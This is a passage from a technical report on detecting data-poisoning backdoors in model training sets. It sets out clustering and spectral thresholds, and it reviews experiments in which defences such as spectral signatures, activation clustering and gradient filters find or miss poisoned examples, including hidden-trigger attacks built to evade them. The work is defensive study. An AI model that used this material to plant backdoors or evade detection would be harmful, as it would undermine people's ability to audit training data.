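Smaller cliques take longer to find. Kunisky and Mao find cliques of size 0.21√n in about n^2.79 time, where the best earlier method needed n^3.5. So a polynomial-time algorithm can find a clique of 250 points in a million, or 0.25√n, although these exponents leave out factors that could be large in practice. The conjecture is about what happens as n grows, so it doesn't rule out finding a clique of any particular size k at a fixed n.

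The planted submatrix, the table of noise with a hidden block of raised entries described earlier, is closer to a similarity matrix. Choi, Patil and Rinaldo (2026), in *On Statistical-Computational Gaps in Graph Combinatorial Testing Problems*, worked out how large the raise must be in a symmetric version. Centring the table makes a test that sums all its entries useless. Without that test, an exhaustive search needs a raise of about 1/√k standard deviations, and a fast test needs about 1. For small blocks, the best fast test uses only the largest entry. These growth rates omit logarithmic factors, and the lower limit for fast tests depends on a conjecture about low-degree polynomials.

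The cluster raises its entries in a similarity matrix by ρ/√p standard deviations, so raises of 1/√k and 1 correspond to a ρ of about 6 and 100. These values leave out logarithmic factors of 2√(ln(n/k)), or 5.8, and 2√(ln n), or 7.4. Multiplying by them gives 36 and 743 again. An eigenvector search of a planted submatrix needs a raise of √n/k, or 4, which corresponds to a ρ of 400. The agreement is reassuring because the entries of a similarity matrix depend on one another, unlike those of a planted submatrix.

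A planted clique resembles a submatrix with a raise of one standard deviation, or a ρ of 100. At that strength, a cluster needs 1,000 members to show in the spectrum. If the improved clique algorithms worked equally well on similarity matrices, 332 members would be enough. But their proofs assume independent edges, so this would need testing.

### When the whole collection consists of small clusters

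Other theorems deal directly with vectors, but they assume that the entire dataset divides into K clusters of similar size. A million examples would make 4,000 clusters of 250. Even, Giraud and Verzelen (2024) studied this problem in *Computation-information gap in high-dimensional clustering* for vectors with at least as many dimensions as there are examples. They found two boundaries in signal strength. Clustering is impossible below the first, which has the same form as the exhaustive-search formula above. An exhaustive version of k-means succeeds above it, but fast algorithms succeed only above the second boundary, which is the smaller of √(np)/k and √p, apart from constants and logarithms.

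Even and colleagues (2025) extended the lower bound to vectors with fewer dimensions than there are examples, but the bound still requires p to be at least about (ln n)^5. That is about 500,000 for a million examples, so the bound doesn't cover the worked example, where p = 10,000. Where it applies, it matches the spectral threshold, including the constant, for clusters of more than about √n members. For smaller clusters, single-linkage clustering does better than the spectral method. It joins the closest pair of examples, then the next closest, and so on, which is the pair comparison from the start of this section, and it succeeds once ρ reaches the order of √(p ln n). In theory, single linkage starts to do better when clusters shrink to √n members, or 1,000, but in the worked example the logarithmic factor lowers that size to about 135.

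The lower bound for small clusters would be weak at practical sizes even if p were large enough. It proves that low-degree polynomials fail, but only for separations below about √p / (ln n)⁹. For a million examples, (ln n)⁹ is about 20 billion, so the bound doesn't rule out any practical search. It describes how the problem grows with size, but doesn't show that a ρ of 100 or 200 is out of reach.

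Compressed vectors can have fewer dimensions than there are clusters, as when 400 sampled weight settings leave an effective dimension of 385. *The low-degree sample complexity of clustering Gaussian mixtures* (Carpentier and Verzelen, November 2026) shows that methods using products of three or more coordinates can then beat both eigenvectors and distances between pairs. For randomly placed clusters, this happens only when the number of examples, n, exceeds the square of the number of clusters, K². With 4,000 clusters, that means more than 16 million examples. *Low-degree polynomials lower bounds for clustering in small dimension* (Carpentier and Verzelen, October 2026) shows how badly eigenvectors can do with so few dimensions, by arranging the cluster centres so that the covariance matrix is identical to that of pure noise.

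Research on stochastic block models found the same change at √n. Chin and colleagues beat the Kesten–Stigum threshold by counting certain paths through a sparse graph, and asked whether a new, lower threshold was the true limit for fast algorithms. In *Phase Transition for Stochastic Block Model with more than √n Communities*, Carpentier, Giraud and Verzelen (2025) proved that low-degree polynomials fail below this new threshold for graphs of any density, and that counting cliques or paths succeeds above it for some densities. Their sequel, *Phase Transition for Stochastic Block Model with more than √n Communities (II)* (2025), covered the remaining densities with an algorithm that counts a more elaborate pattern made from a thickened loop and appears unrelated to eigenvectors.

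Suppose a graph of a million points has 4,000 communities, and one in 740 pairs of points from different communities is linked. The Kesten–Stigum threshold requires the chance of a link between two points in the same community to be 0.15 higher than that. The new threshold requires a difference of about 0.07, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

These clustering and block-model results assume communities of equal or comparable size. Chin and colleagues use equal sizes, Even and colleagues allow sizes to differ by a constant factor, and Carpentier, Giraud and Verzelen assign each point to a community uniformly at random. None covers 250 poisoned documents among 999,750 others that belong to no cluster or to a few huge ones. The clique and submatrix results do describe a single small group in a large background.

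### How firm is the evidence that the gap is real?

Nobody has proved that finding small clusters is hard for every fast algorithm. Most of the evidence concerns low-degree polynomials. These are formulas that multiply a few entries of the data at a time and add up the products. With about log n entries per product, they can imitate eigenvector methods and many other standard algorithms. Theorists measure how well the best such formula f separates planted data from pure noise:

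$$\text{advantage}=\max_f\frac{|\text{mean of }f\text{ on planted data}-\text{mean of }f\text{ on noise}|}{\text{standard deviation of }f\text{ on noise}}$$

If the advantage stays bounded as n grows, researchers take that as a sign that the problem is hard. In 2018 Hopkins stated this rule of thumb as a precise conjecture. It covers problems in which the entries of the pure-noise data are independent, relabelling the points makes no difference, and the planted data include a little noise. The conjecture is that if polynomials of degree slightly above log n fail on such a problem, all polynomial-time algorithms fail too.

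*The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, July 2026) disproves that conjecture with a random graph built using error-correcting codes. Each point has a hidden string of bits, and a random rule decides whether two points are joined by combining their strings. Any small set of edges looks exactly like coin flips, so low-degree polynomials have no advantage. But the hidden strings make some columns of a larger table of bits depend on one another, and Gaussian elimination detects this in time proportional to the size of the graph. The test still works after noise replaces a small fixed share of the edges.

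Each earlier counterexample failed to meet at least one of the conjecture's conditions. Some worked only without noise or with noise that left part of the data untouched, some lacked the symmetry, some used pure-noise data whose entries weren't independent, and one needed more than polynomial time. *Expanders Meet Reed-Muller* (2026) gives another counterexample that lacks the symmetry. In it, a polynomial-time algorithm solves a noisy system of equations that low-degree methods predict will take exponential time.

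Even when the conjecture's conditions hold, researchers have proved little about what low-degree failure rules out. Hsieh, Kane and colleagues (2026) showed in *Rigorous Implications of the Low-Degree Heuristic* that, for a symmetric matrix with Gaussian noise, low-degree failure rules out any test based on counting a single pattern of fixed size. They have not yet proved the same result for patterns with about log n points, which they would need to rule out eigenvector methods or a test of the largest entry.

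These setbacks matter less for clustering than they might seem to, because the counterexamples depend on exact algebraic structure that gradient noise is unlikely to have. The lower bounds also still hold for low-degree polynomials, which include most of the methods a searcher would think of using. In their November paper, Carpentier and Verzelen acknowledge Mao's result but still count low-degree failure among the most convincing signs of a computational barrier, because on so many problems it coincides with the failure of the best known algorithms. That judgement seems fair, but it rests on a track record, and a single new algorithm could change it.

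In October 2026, algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted a more famous assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It said that deciding whether a logical formula with n variables can be satisfied takes time 2^(εn) for some fixed ε above zero. The new exponent is only slightly smaller than n. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) explains the refutation and shows that many results based on the old hypothesis still hold, with small changes, under a weaker one from 1990. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) traces the constants in OpenAI's proof. For formulas with a bounded number of clauses per variable, the proof guarantees an improvement on trying every assignment only when the number of variables and clauses has more than a billion binary digits.

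The refutation doesn't directly affect planted cliques. The hypothesis was about the hardest possible formulas, while the clique conjecture is about typical random graphs. The evidence Kunisky and Mao list for the clique conjecture is a set of proofs that particular families of algorithms fail, and those proofs don't use the hypothesis. A slightly faster exponential algorithm for formulas also doesn't help find planted cliques, because checking all sets of about 2 log₂ n points takes roughly n^(2 log₂ n) steps, which is far too slow for a million points but already far below 2^n.

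### Growing a cluster from a close pair

Local clustering starts from one example or one close pair and adds similar examples, without computing eigenvectors of the whole matrix. It can find clusters at a much lower ρ than the 743 that pair comparison seemed to need. That figure is for a typical pair of members, but 250 members form 31,125 pairs, and some of those pairs are more similar than average by chance.

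A cluster with ρ = 350 is below the spectral threshold, but a search over pairs can still find it. If the searcher keeps only pairs with an inner product above 743, about two pairs of members pass, and there is a 3% chance that any accidental pair does. The searcher then averages the two vectors in a surviving pair, which cancels part of their noise, and compares every other example with the average. Members now score nearly 5 standard deviations above outsiders on average, so a cut at 5 finds about 100 of them and usually no outsiders. Averaging those 100 estimates the cluster's direction well enough that the remaining members are easy to find. In this model, the method outperforms the spectrum for clusters of up to about 300 members, more than twice the largest size at which a typical pair stands out before the cluster shows up in the spectrum.

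Comparing all pairs takes about 5,000 trillion multiplications, which a modern GPU can do in minutes, and only the pairs above the cut need storing.

A lower cut lets in accidental pairs, but a second test can remove most of them. *Recovering Small Communities in the Planted Partition Model* (Gösgens and Dreveton, 2025) analyses a simple rule that keeps a link between two points only if they have at least two neighbours in common, then reports each connected group that remains. The rule works without being given the number or sizes of the communities. Its guarantee covers any mix of community sizes, and if links between communities are sparse enough, the rule exactly recovers groups as small as a multiple of log n, where n is the number of points.

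To apply the rule here, the searcher can link two examples when their cosine exceeds 0.04, four times the typical accidental size. About one unrelated pair in 32,000 passes, which leaves 16 million accidental links, about 32 per example. Two unrelated examples rarely share even one neighbour, so the rule removes all but a few dozen of these links. If the cluster has ρ = 250, only 6% of the pairs inside it pass the cut, giving about 1,850 links. Two linked members share an average of 0.9 neighbours within the cluster, and about a fifth of linked pairs share two or more. Roughly 400 links therefore remain, about three per member, which is enough to connect most of the cluster into one group. The remaining accidental links are mostly isolated pairs.

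The rule works at a lower ρ than the single-pair method because it requires several fairly high similarities instead of a single extreme one. The cut-off matrix described earlier, in which every cosine above 0.03 becomes 1 and the rest become 0, has a similar advantage. A cluster with ρ = 300 gives that matrix an eigenvalue of about 125, while the matrix's noise eigenvalues stay below 100. The spectral threshold of 400 therefore applies to ordinary eigenvectors of the cosine matrix, and a searcher can find clusters below it by transforming the matrix.

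Gösgens and Dreveton also argue against judging such searches by accuracy. A method that labels all million examples as background is 99.975% accurate even though it finds no clusters. They instead use a correlation computed over pairs of examples, which is 1 for a perfect grouping and averages zero for a random one.

Methods based on pairs are more sensitive to irregularities in real data. They depend on how rarely chance produces a large cosine, and the calculations assume that chance cosines follow a normal distribution. If 1% of pairs share a topic and have cosines around 0.1, about 5 billion links pass the cut and hide the cluster. One remedy is to remove each vector's components along the leading eigenvectors before comparing the vectors. This removes the strong topics but little of a weak cluster's signal, because a cluster below the spectral threshold barely overlaps with those eigenvectors.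 Removing 300 directions out of 10,000 takes away about 3% of its signal, unless the cluster points in the same direction as a topic. Duplicates need to be removed first, because two copies have a cosine of 1.

### Starting from a known example

The search is much easier if the searcher has one example of the behaviour. The example could be a poisoned document found by hand or a strange response from the model. The searcher can compute a gradient for the response as if it were a training example. The search then takes a million comparisons instead of half a trillion, so there are fewer accidental similarities that could be mistaken for real ones.

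More known members help further, because averaging m of them divides the noise variance by m. A member's expected score against the average is then

$$\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{\rho+p/m}}$$

noise standard deviations, and the highest of a million outsiders scores about 5.3. Setting the two equal gives the ρ at which a typical member beats every outsider:

| Known members | ρ needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 540 |
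| 3 | 318 |
| 10 | 181 |
| 100 | 68 |
| Unlimited (exact direction known) | 28 |

A searcher with only one known member can find clusters with ρ below 540 by using that member to filter the examples, then computing eigenvectors on those that remain. Suppose ρ is 200. Members score about 2 standard deviations above outsiders on average, which is too little to identify them individually. But keeping every example that scores above that level retains about half the members and only 2.3% of the outsiders. Among the 23,000 examples that remain, the spectral threshold is about 120, so the cluster shows clearly. Projecting the full million onto the new eigenvector then finds the members that the filter dropped. In the simple model, this works down to a ρ of about 170.

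Alon, Krivelevich and Sudakov used the same idea for planted cliques in 1998. If a point belongs to the clique, its neighbours include all the other members but only half of the remaining points. Restricting the search to those neighbours halves n while hardly changing k, so an algorithm that needs k to exceed a multiple of √n can find a clique √2 times smaller. Each further known member lowers the limit by the same factor. Without a known member, the algorithm has to guess. Kunisky and Mao describe how guessing sets of s points at random multiplies the running time by about n^(s/2).

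A searcher with no known example could also pick examples at random and run the filter on each. One example in 4,000 belongs to the cluster, so finding one would take about 4,000 attempts on average. Each attempt needs one pass over the data and an eigenvector calculation on 23,000 examples, so the search would take a lot of computing but is feasible. With so many attempts, the searcher should require a wider margin above the noise before believing a result.

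Real searches usually start with an example of the behaviour but no confirmed members of the cluster. Their results are likely to resemble those of the 2026 experiments by Sindlinger and colleagues, described earlier. Even with the best measure for each property, only 26% to 86% of the ten most influential training sentences in those experiments had the property that the question tested.

A list like that can serve as the next seed even if many of its entries are wrong. If a share h of ten retrieved examples are true members and the rest are random, their average keeps a fraction h of the signal and reduces the noise by a factor of about √10. The average is therefore a better seed than a single known member when h√10 is above 1, which requires h to be above about 32%. Four of the six properties in the experiments exceed that threshold. Reflexives such as "himself", at 30%, and Wikipedia facts,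 at 26%, fall just below it, so averaging the top ten for those would make the search slightly worse.

The wrong entries are often not random, though. A search that grew from sentences mentioning only one of the two names in a fact could drift towards everything written about that person or place. Searchers can guard against this with the subtraction that Sindlinger and colleagues used, but only if they start from a known behaviour rather than clustering blindly. For a backdoor, they would take each example's influence on the model's response to a prompt containing the trigger, and subtract its influence on the normal response to the same prompt without the trigger. This removes much of the effect of the prompt's topic and style, which would otherwise draw ordinary documents into the cluster.

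## Finding backdoor examples: what planted tests have shown

The thresholds so far come from a model that assumes well-behaved noise. Experimenters can check these thresholds on real networks by planting backdoors, because they then know which examples are poisoned and can count how many a search finds.

### Spectral signatures

Most of these tests use, or try to beat, a method from *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, which Brandon Tran, Jerry Li and Aleksander Madry published in 2018. The defender trains a classifier on the suspect data. For each label, they take every example's activations at a late layer, subtract the average, and find the leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix. Each example's score is the square of its centred activations' projection onto that eigenvector. The defender deletes the highest-scoring examples in every class and trains a new network on the rest.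 The number deleted per class is 1.5 times an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples, which the defender has to guess.

The method relies on training to make the poisoned examples stand out. A trigger predicts the label very reliably, so training tends to make the network represent it strongly. When Tran, Li and Madry applied the same procedure to raw pixels, the signal was too weak to detect.

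They support the method with a lemma. Let a fraction ε of a class be poisoned, let Δ be the vector from the clean mean to the poisoned mean, and suppose that neither group has variance above σ² in any direction. If

$$\|\Delta\|^2\ge\frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

then some cut-off along the leading eigenvector leaves less than a fraction ε of the clean examples outside it and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned ones inside. The proof first shows that the eigenvector must point roughly towards Δ. The gap between the means adds variance ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² in that direction, while everything else adds at most σ² in any direction, so the squared cosine between the eigenvector and Δ is at least 2/3. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much of any distribution can lie far from its mean, then guarantees the cut-off.

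With σ² = 1, the lemma requires ρ to be at least 6n/k. For 250 examples in a million, that is 24,000, or 60 times the BBP threshold of 400. The BBP calculation assumes equal noise in every direction, so an extra variance of only 0.1 is detectable. The lemma also covers clean data with variance σ² in one direction and almost none in the others, where the cluster must add more than σ² for its direction to have the largest variance. It also covers heavy-tailed data. Chebyshev's inequality allows 250 points in a million to lie 63 standard deviations from the mean, whereas normal noise would rarely put even one beyond 5 or 6.

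Real activations have uneven noise, so the lemma's assumptions fit them better. But its condition is sufficient, not necessary, and searches can succeed even when it is far from met.

### Checking the theory on one attack

Tran, Li and Madry published enough measurements to check this for an attack on CIFAR-10 that labelled images of planes with a small trigger as "bird". Adding these images moved the mean of the bird class by 6.19.

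The calculation also needs the number of poisoned images. They plot 500 poisoned images against 5,000 clean ones, and report that for this attack 5% poison was too little to install the backdoor reliably but 10% was enough. The measurements also rule out 250 poisoned images, because a mean shift of 6.19 from that many would imply a singular value of at least 2,007, but the largest they observed was 1,613.

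With 500 images, poison makes up one eleventh of the class, so the distance between the clean and poisoned means is 11 × 6.19, or 68.1. The cluster's singular value is therefore

$$\sqrt{500\left(1-\frac{500}{5500}\right)}\times 68.1\approx 1{,}450$$

This is larger than anything in the clean class, so the cluster should come first in the spectrum, as it does:

| Singular values | First | Second | Third |
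|---|---|---|---|
| Clean birds | 1,194 | 1,116 | 968 |
| Birds and poisoned planes | 1,613 | 1,207 | 1,130 |

The observed value exceeds 1,450 because the images also vary along that direction for other reasons. The two largest singular values of the clean class reappear almost unchanged as the second and third largest.

The largest variance in the clean class is 1,194²/5,000, or 285, so the lemma requires a squared distance of about 18,800. The actual squared distance was 4,640, about a quarter of that, and the cluster still came first.

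If 250 poisoned images were equally far from the clean ones, their singular value would be about 1,050, slightly below the clean class's 1,194. The poison and the ordinary variation among birds could then mix in the same eigenvectors. The removal results are consistent with this. Across 18 attacks with 500 poisoned images each, the method missed 19 of the 9,000. With 250 images each, it missed 116 of 4,500, almost half of them in a single attack. After retraining, the trigger's success rate was always within 1.5 percentage points of the rate for a network trained on clean data.

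The method produced many false alarms. To remove 250 poisoned images, it deleted 375 images from each of the ten classes, so at least 3,500 of the 3,750 deleted images were clean. Deleting that many images hardly changes a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy on clean images.

Tran, Li and Madry also merged cats and dogs into a single class of "pets", to see whether natural variety would hide the poisoned images. The method still left no more than six of them in any test. That is encouraging, but a text collection may contain hundreds of topics. Even on CIFAR-10, the method missed almost all the poisoned images in some of the 250-image attacks in the SPECTRE tests described earlier.

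### Activation clustering and blended poison

Bryant Chen and colleagues proposed activation clustering in the same year. It also examines one label at a time, but splits the examples into two groups instead of giving them outlier scores. In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, Tamang (2026) projects the activations of each class onto their ten leading directions, runs k-means with two centres, and treats the smaller group as poison only if it makes up at most 35% of the class. The size limit is there because k-means returns two groups even for a clean class.

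Both methods rely on poisoned examples being separate from clean ones with the same label, which an attacker can try to prevent. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020) slightly changed the pixels of images from the target category until a network's internal features for them resembled those of triggered images from another category. The altered images were still correctly labelled and had no visible trigger. Training a classifier on them reduced its accuracy on triggered images from 99% to 44%.

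Saha and colleagues then tested spectral signatures on ten of these attacks, each with 100 poisoned images and 800 clean ones in the target class. They supplied the target class, so the defence did not have to identify it. The defence removed 135 images per attack. Removing that many at random would catch 15 poisoned images on average. The defence caught none in eight attacks, and 8 and 55 in the other two.

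Cluster size doesn't explain this failure, because 100 images in 900 are about as favourable a case as 250 in 5,250. Saha and colleagues attribute it to the lack of separation between the poisoned and clean images. Their set-up may also have contributed, because they froze every layer of the network except the last. Spectral signatures depend on training making the trigger more prominent in the features, which could not happen with those layers frozen.

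Ordinary visible triggers can also defeat both methods. Jin, Sun and Rinard (2021), in *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks*, ran 24 attacks on CIFAR-10 with small pixel triggers and 250, 500 or 1,000 poisoned images. They counted a defence as successful if the trigger worked less than 1% of the time after retraining. The best of three earlier defences, which included spectral signatures and activation clustering, succeeded against only five of the attacks.

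Their own method succeeded in 22, without using eigenvectors or distances. It works because training on clean data doesn't help a model predict poisoned labels, or vice versa. The method trains a model on part of the data, keeps the examples with the lowest loss, and repeats this on the shrinking set until, ideally, only clean or only poisoned examples remain. It sets that group aside and starts again on the rest. Finally, a model trained on each group votes on the labels in the others, and the groups that win a majority stay in the dataset.

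The method requires many rounds of training. When the trigger was a larger image, such as a copyright sign, it stopped only 12 of 24 attacks on CIFAR-10, and only one of the eight that used 1,000 poisoned images.

### When half the class is poisoned

A larger cluster should be easier to find, but in Tamang's tests on CIFAR-10 in September 2026, both methods collapsed at the highest poison rate. The attacker put a white square on images from other classes and gave them all the same label. The poison rates are shares of the whole dataset of 50,000 images, so the share of the target class is much higher:

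| Poison rate in whole dataset | Poisoned images in target class | Share of class | Spectral AUROC | Highest possible AUROC | Poison found by clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 of 5,500 | 9% | 0.93 | 0.96 | 92% |
| 5% | 2,500 of 7,500 | 33% | 0.81 | 0.85 | 96% |
| 10% | 5,000 of 10,000 | 50% | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0% |

The backdoor itself worked 97% of the time at the 10% rate, so there was something to find.

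Part of the fall in AUROC comes from how Tamang measured it. Tamang converted each image's score to a rank within its class before pooling all ten classes, so the most unusual image in a clean class tied with the most unusual image in the poisoned one. This limits the AUROC of even a perfect method. Undoing the pooling gives an AUROC within the target class of about 0.97, 0.94 and 0.58. The method therefore still worked well at 5% but did fail at 10%.

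Tamang reports that failure as unexplained, but the way the score works would account for it. The class mean lies between the clean and poisoned means, ε‖Δ‖ from the clean mean and (1 − ε)‖Δ‖ from the poisoned one. When 9% of the class is poisoned, the poisoned mean is about ten times as far from the class mean as the clean mean is. At 33% it is about twice as far, and at 50% the distances are equal. Because the score squares the distance, it then can't separate the poisoned images from the clean ones.

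The eigenvector should be clearest when half the examples are poisoned, because for a given n and ρ, the cluster's strength k(1 − k/n)ρ is greatest when k is half of n. The signed positions along the eigenvector would put the two halves on opposite sides of zero, but would not show which half was poisoned.

Activation clustering flagged none of the 50,000 images in any of the five training runs. The poison made up half the class, above Tamang's limit of 35%, so the rule would suppress even an accurate split. Nobody has checked whether the suppressed groups matched the poison. Raising the limit would increase false alarms, which already occurred on clean data. Two of the five clean runs flagged 1,731 and 1,499 images, and the other three flagged none.

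Clustering worked much better on a set of 4,708 chest X-rays. It found over 99% of the poisoned images at all three rates, including when they formed a cluster of about 47 in a class of 1,261. The network probably represented a bright white square very differently from anything in a normal X-ray.

### Code models

Tests on text and code usually search the whole dataset, because there are no class labels to divide it. Le and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a model describe any triggered Python function as one that loads safely from disk. They used three kinds of trigger. A fixed trigger was always the same piece of unused code, a grammatical trigger was unused code generated at random, and an adaptive trigger renamed variables to suit the surrounding program.

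They compared 28 settings of spectral signatures, varying the number of eigenvectors, the share of data removed and the model that supplied the activations. The table gives the backdoor's success rate after filtering and retraining, first for the setting that earlier studies used and then for the best setting they found:

| Trigger | 1% of dataset poisoned | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0%, 0% | 98%, 28% | 100%, 42% |
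| Grammatical | 0%, 0% | 100%, 4% | 100%, 99% |
| Adaptive | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 39%, 14% |

The best settings are optimistic, since Le and colleagues chose them after measuring the success rates, and a defender wouldn't know those.

The defence did worse with more poison, although a larger cluster should produce a larger eigenvalue. One reason is that this test measures how much poison the filter leaves behind. To keep the remaining poison to 0.1% of the original dataset, the filter has to find 90% of the poison at a 1% poison rate, but 99% at a 10% rate. Consistent with this, the share of poison found had almost no correlation with the defence's success at the 5% and 10% rates. The share of the remaining data that was clean predicted success better.

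A backdoor can survive even when a filter misses only a small share of the poison. Le and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-Coder, a more recent model with 1.5 billion parameters, at a 1% poison rate. They used 50 eigenvectors to filter out examples with the fixed trigger. The remaining data was 99.92% clean, so the filter had missed about 7% of the poison, and the backdoor still worked every time. In a dataset of 250,000 functions, 7% of the poison would be about 175 examples, more than the 50 to 90 that Souly and colleagues needed to install a backdoor by fine-tuning GPT-3.5-turbo. However, the success rates for Qwen are all multiples of 12.5%, so the test may have used as few as eight triggered functions.

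### Gradient filters for fine-tuning data

Gradients have given the best results on language data. In *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining*, Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested a filter called GraCeFul on question-answering data for Meta's Llama-2-7B language model. They poisoned 10% of each dataset by putting a trigger in the question and adding a sentence to the answer that contained a malicious link.

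The filter computes each example's gradient for the output layer, or unembedding. It treats this gradient as an image and applies a cosine transform, the operation behind JPEG compression. It keeps the lowest-frequency 1/64 of the result and reduces that to 32 numbers per example. It then divides the examples into two clusters by cosine similarity and discards the smaller one as poison. The model doesn't need to train on the poisoned data first.

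GraCeFul found 98.4% to 100% of the poisoned examples on three of the four datasets and 87% to 89% on the fourth, WebQA. The scores imply that it never discarded a clean example. They also imply that about 340 of WebQA's 3,400 examples were poisoned, so the filter missed 37 to 43 of them. These were too few to install the backdoor, which failed on every dataset after filtering.

An older filter, CUBE, clusters the activations of a model that has already trained on the data. It found all the poisoned examples, but 46% to 86% of the examples it discarded were clean. GraCeFul worked as well with gradients from the last attention layer as with those from the output layer, but when it used gradients from the first layer, the backdoor still worked 60% to 99% of the time.

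These attacks are unusually easy to find because every poisoned answer ends with the same sentence, which a search for repeated text would also catch. The output layer's gradient depends directly on the words the model is trained to produce, so the filter may be detecting the shared sentence rather than the link between trigger and behaviour. A backdoor with varied outputs would be a better test.

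Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, avoid comparing examples at all. Their filter takes the output-layer gradient of a single example, which is a matrix, and computes its 16 largest singular values. Dividing each by their total gives shares p₁ to p₁₆, and the example's score is their entropy:

$$H=-\frac{1}{\log 16}\sum_{j=1}^{16}p_j\log p_j$$

The score is near 0 if one singular value dominates and 1 if all 16 are equal. Poisoned examples tend to score higher. Zhao and colleagues say this is because the model has to learn both the normal task and the backdoor from such an example, which spreads the example's gradient over more directions.

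Answer length could also explain the rise in entropy. The output-layer gradient is a sum with one term for each predicted token, and each term adds at most one direction. Adding a sentence to a short answer adds more terms, so it could raise the entropy whether or not the sentence is malicious.

GradSentry found all the poisoned examples in the same four datasets, at poison rates from 1% to 90%. The clustering filters did badly at both extremes. When most of the data is poisoned, for example, discarding the smaller cluster removes the clean data.

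Scoring examples one at a time also avoids the spectral threshold. Adding clean examples won't hide the poisoned ones, but it will produce more false alarms. When 10% of the examples were poisoned, GradSentry wrongly flagged 8% to 10% of the clean examples in the WebQA dataset, but only three or four of about 4,500 in the CoQA dataset. At the CoQA rate, a million examples with 250 poisoned ones would produce roughly 700 to 900 false alarms, few enough to check by hand. At the WebQA rate, they would produce 80,000 to 100,000.

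Even at the WebQA rate, keeping all the poisoned examples and about 9% of the clean ones would lower the ρ required for a clustering search from 400 to about 120. This assumes that the error rates carry over to a much larger and more varied collection, which nobody has tested.

### How close the tests come to 250 in a million

Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) ran the largest experiment here. In *Follow the Gradient*, they computed compressed gradients for 939,343 fine-tuning examples in about an hour on eight H100 GPUs, using only the last four blocks of the model and storing 64 numbers for each layer. This shows that computing gradients for a million examples is practical. However, they ranked the examples by similarity to unsafe responses they already had, rather than looking for unknown clusters. Nobody had planted the harmful examples, so there was also no known set to check the results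 against.

Reddy and colleagues tested whether gradient similarity could separate 6,000 examples of insecure code from 6,000 of secure code. Training on the insecure code makes models behave badly in unrelated conversations, so they scored each example by its gradient similarity to such bad responses. The AUROC was 0.865 for a Mistral model and 0.604 for a Qwen model.

If the scores are roughly normal, an AUROC of 0.865 means a cut-off that keeps half the insecure examples would also keep about 6% of the secure ones. With 250 harmful examples in a million, that cut-off would keep about 125 of them along with 59,000 harmless ones. Using it as a first filter would halve the ρ that a spectral search requires.

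The ratio k/√n is a rough way to compare all these tests, because the spectral threshold for ρ is inversely proportional to it for a given p. In many of the image tests, n is the size of a single class.

| Test | n | k | k/√n | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures, CIFAR-10 | 5,500 | 500 | 6.7 | Missed 0.2% |
| Spectral signatures, CIFAR-10 | 5,250 | 250 | 3.5 | Missed 2.6% |
| SPECTRE, CIFAR-10, one-pixel trigger | 5,125 | 125 | 1.7 | Found 124 |
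| Saha and colleagues, hidden triggers | 900 | 100 | 3.3 | Found none in 8 of 10 attacks |
| Jin and colleagues, pixel triggers | 50,000 | 250 to 1,000 | 1.1 to 4.5 | Stopped 22 of 24 attacks |
| Tamang, clustering, CIFAR-10 | 5,500 | 500 | 6.7 | Found 92% |
| Tamang, clustering, CIFAR-10 | 7,500 | 2,500 | 29 | Found 96% |
| Tamang, clustering, CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 50 | Found none |
| Tamang, clustering, X-rays | 1,261 | 47 | 1.3 | Found over 99% |
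| Le and colleagues, Python code | Not stated | 1% to 10% of n | Unknown | Depended on trigger and setting |
| Wu and colleagues, WebQA | About 3,400 | 340 | 5.8 | Found 87% to 89% |
| Wu and colleagues, CoQA and NQ | About 5,000 | 500 | 7.1 | Found 98% to 100% |
| Zhao and colleagues, WebQA, no clustering | About 3,400 | About 34 | 0.6 | Found all |
| Reddy and colleagues, known target | 12,000 | 6,000 | 55 | AUROC 0.60 and 0.87 |
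| *Backdoor in a million documents* | 1 million | 250 | 0.25 | Not tested |
| *Backdoor in 20 million documents* | 20 million | 250 | 0.06 | Not tested |

None of the planted tests with a known n comes near 250 poisoned examples in a million or more. The largest collection any of them searched blindly had 50,000 examples. SPECTRE comes closest by the ratio of poisoned examples to the square root of the collection size. One of its attacks used 31 images in a class of about 5,000, a ratio of 0.4. But the defence was given the poison rate, and those 31 images made up 0.6% of the class, compared with 0.025% for 250 in a million.

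At the same effective dimension, finding 250 examples in a million requires a signal ρ about 14 times as large as finding 250 in 5,250. A method that succeeds easily on CIFAR-10 could therefore fail completely on a much larger text collection, even if the poison is just as distinctive.

The results are more relevant to a search within one website or supplier. If a single source provides 5,000 documents and all 250 poisoned ones are among them, the proportions match the CIFAR-10 tests. The data would still differ, because these experiments used images or fine-tuning examples rather than pretraining text. Zhao and colleagues say that their filter needs further study before anyone uses it on pretraining data. The models that Souly and colleagues trained with 250 poisoned documents would suit the missing test on pretraining text.

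## Why an effective backdoor can leave a weak trace

The spectral threshold gives the separation ρ that a cluster needs for a spectral method to detect it. A backdoor cluster's actual separation depends partly on what the attacker puts in the data and partly on what training does with it. A backdoor can work without pushing its examples far from the clean ones, so a dangerous cluster can be hard to find.

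### Does training amplify the trigger?

The defence in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* relies on the idea that training amplifies the trigger because the trigger predicts the label. If that is right, the better the network learns a backdoor, the further the poisoned examples should move from the clean ones.

The paper's removal results fit this argument. In its 18 attacks with 250 poisoned images each, the trigger's success rate ranged from 74% to 99.8%. Twelve attacks worked more than 95% of the time, and the filter missed 3 of their 3,000 poisoned images. The other six worked less than 90% of the time, and the filter missed 113 of their 1,500, with about half of those misses coming from the weakest backdoor.

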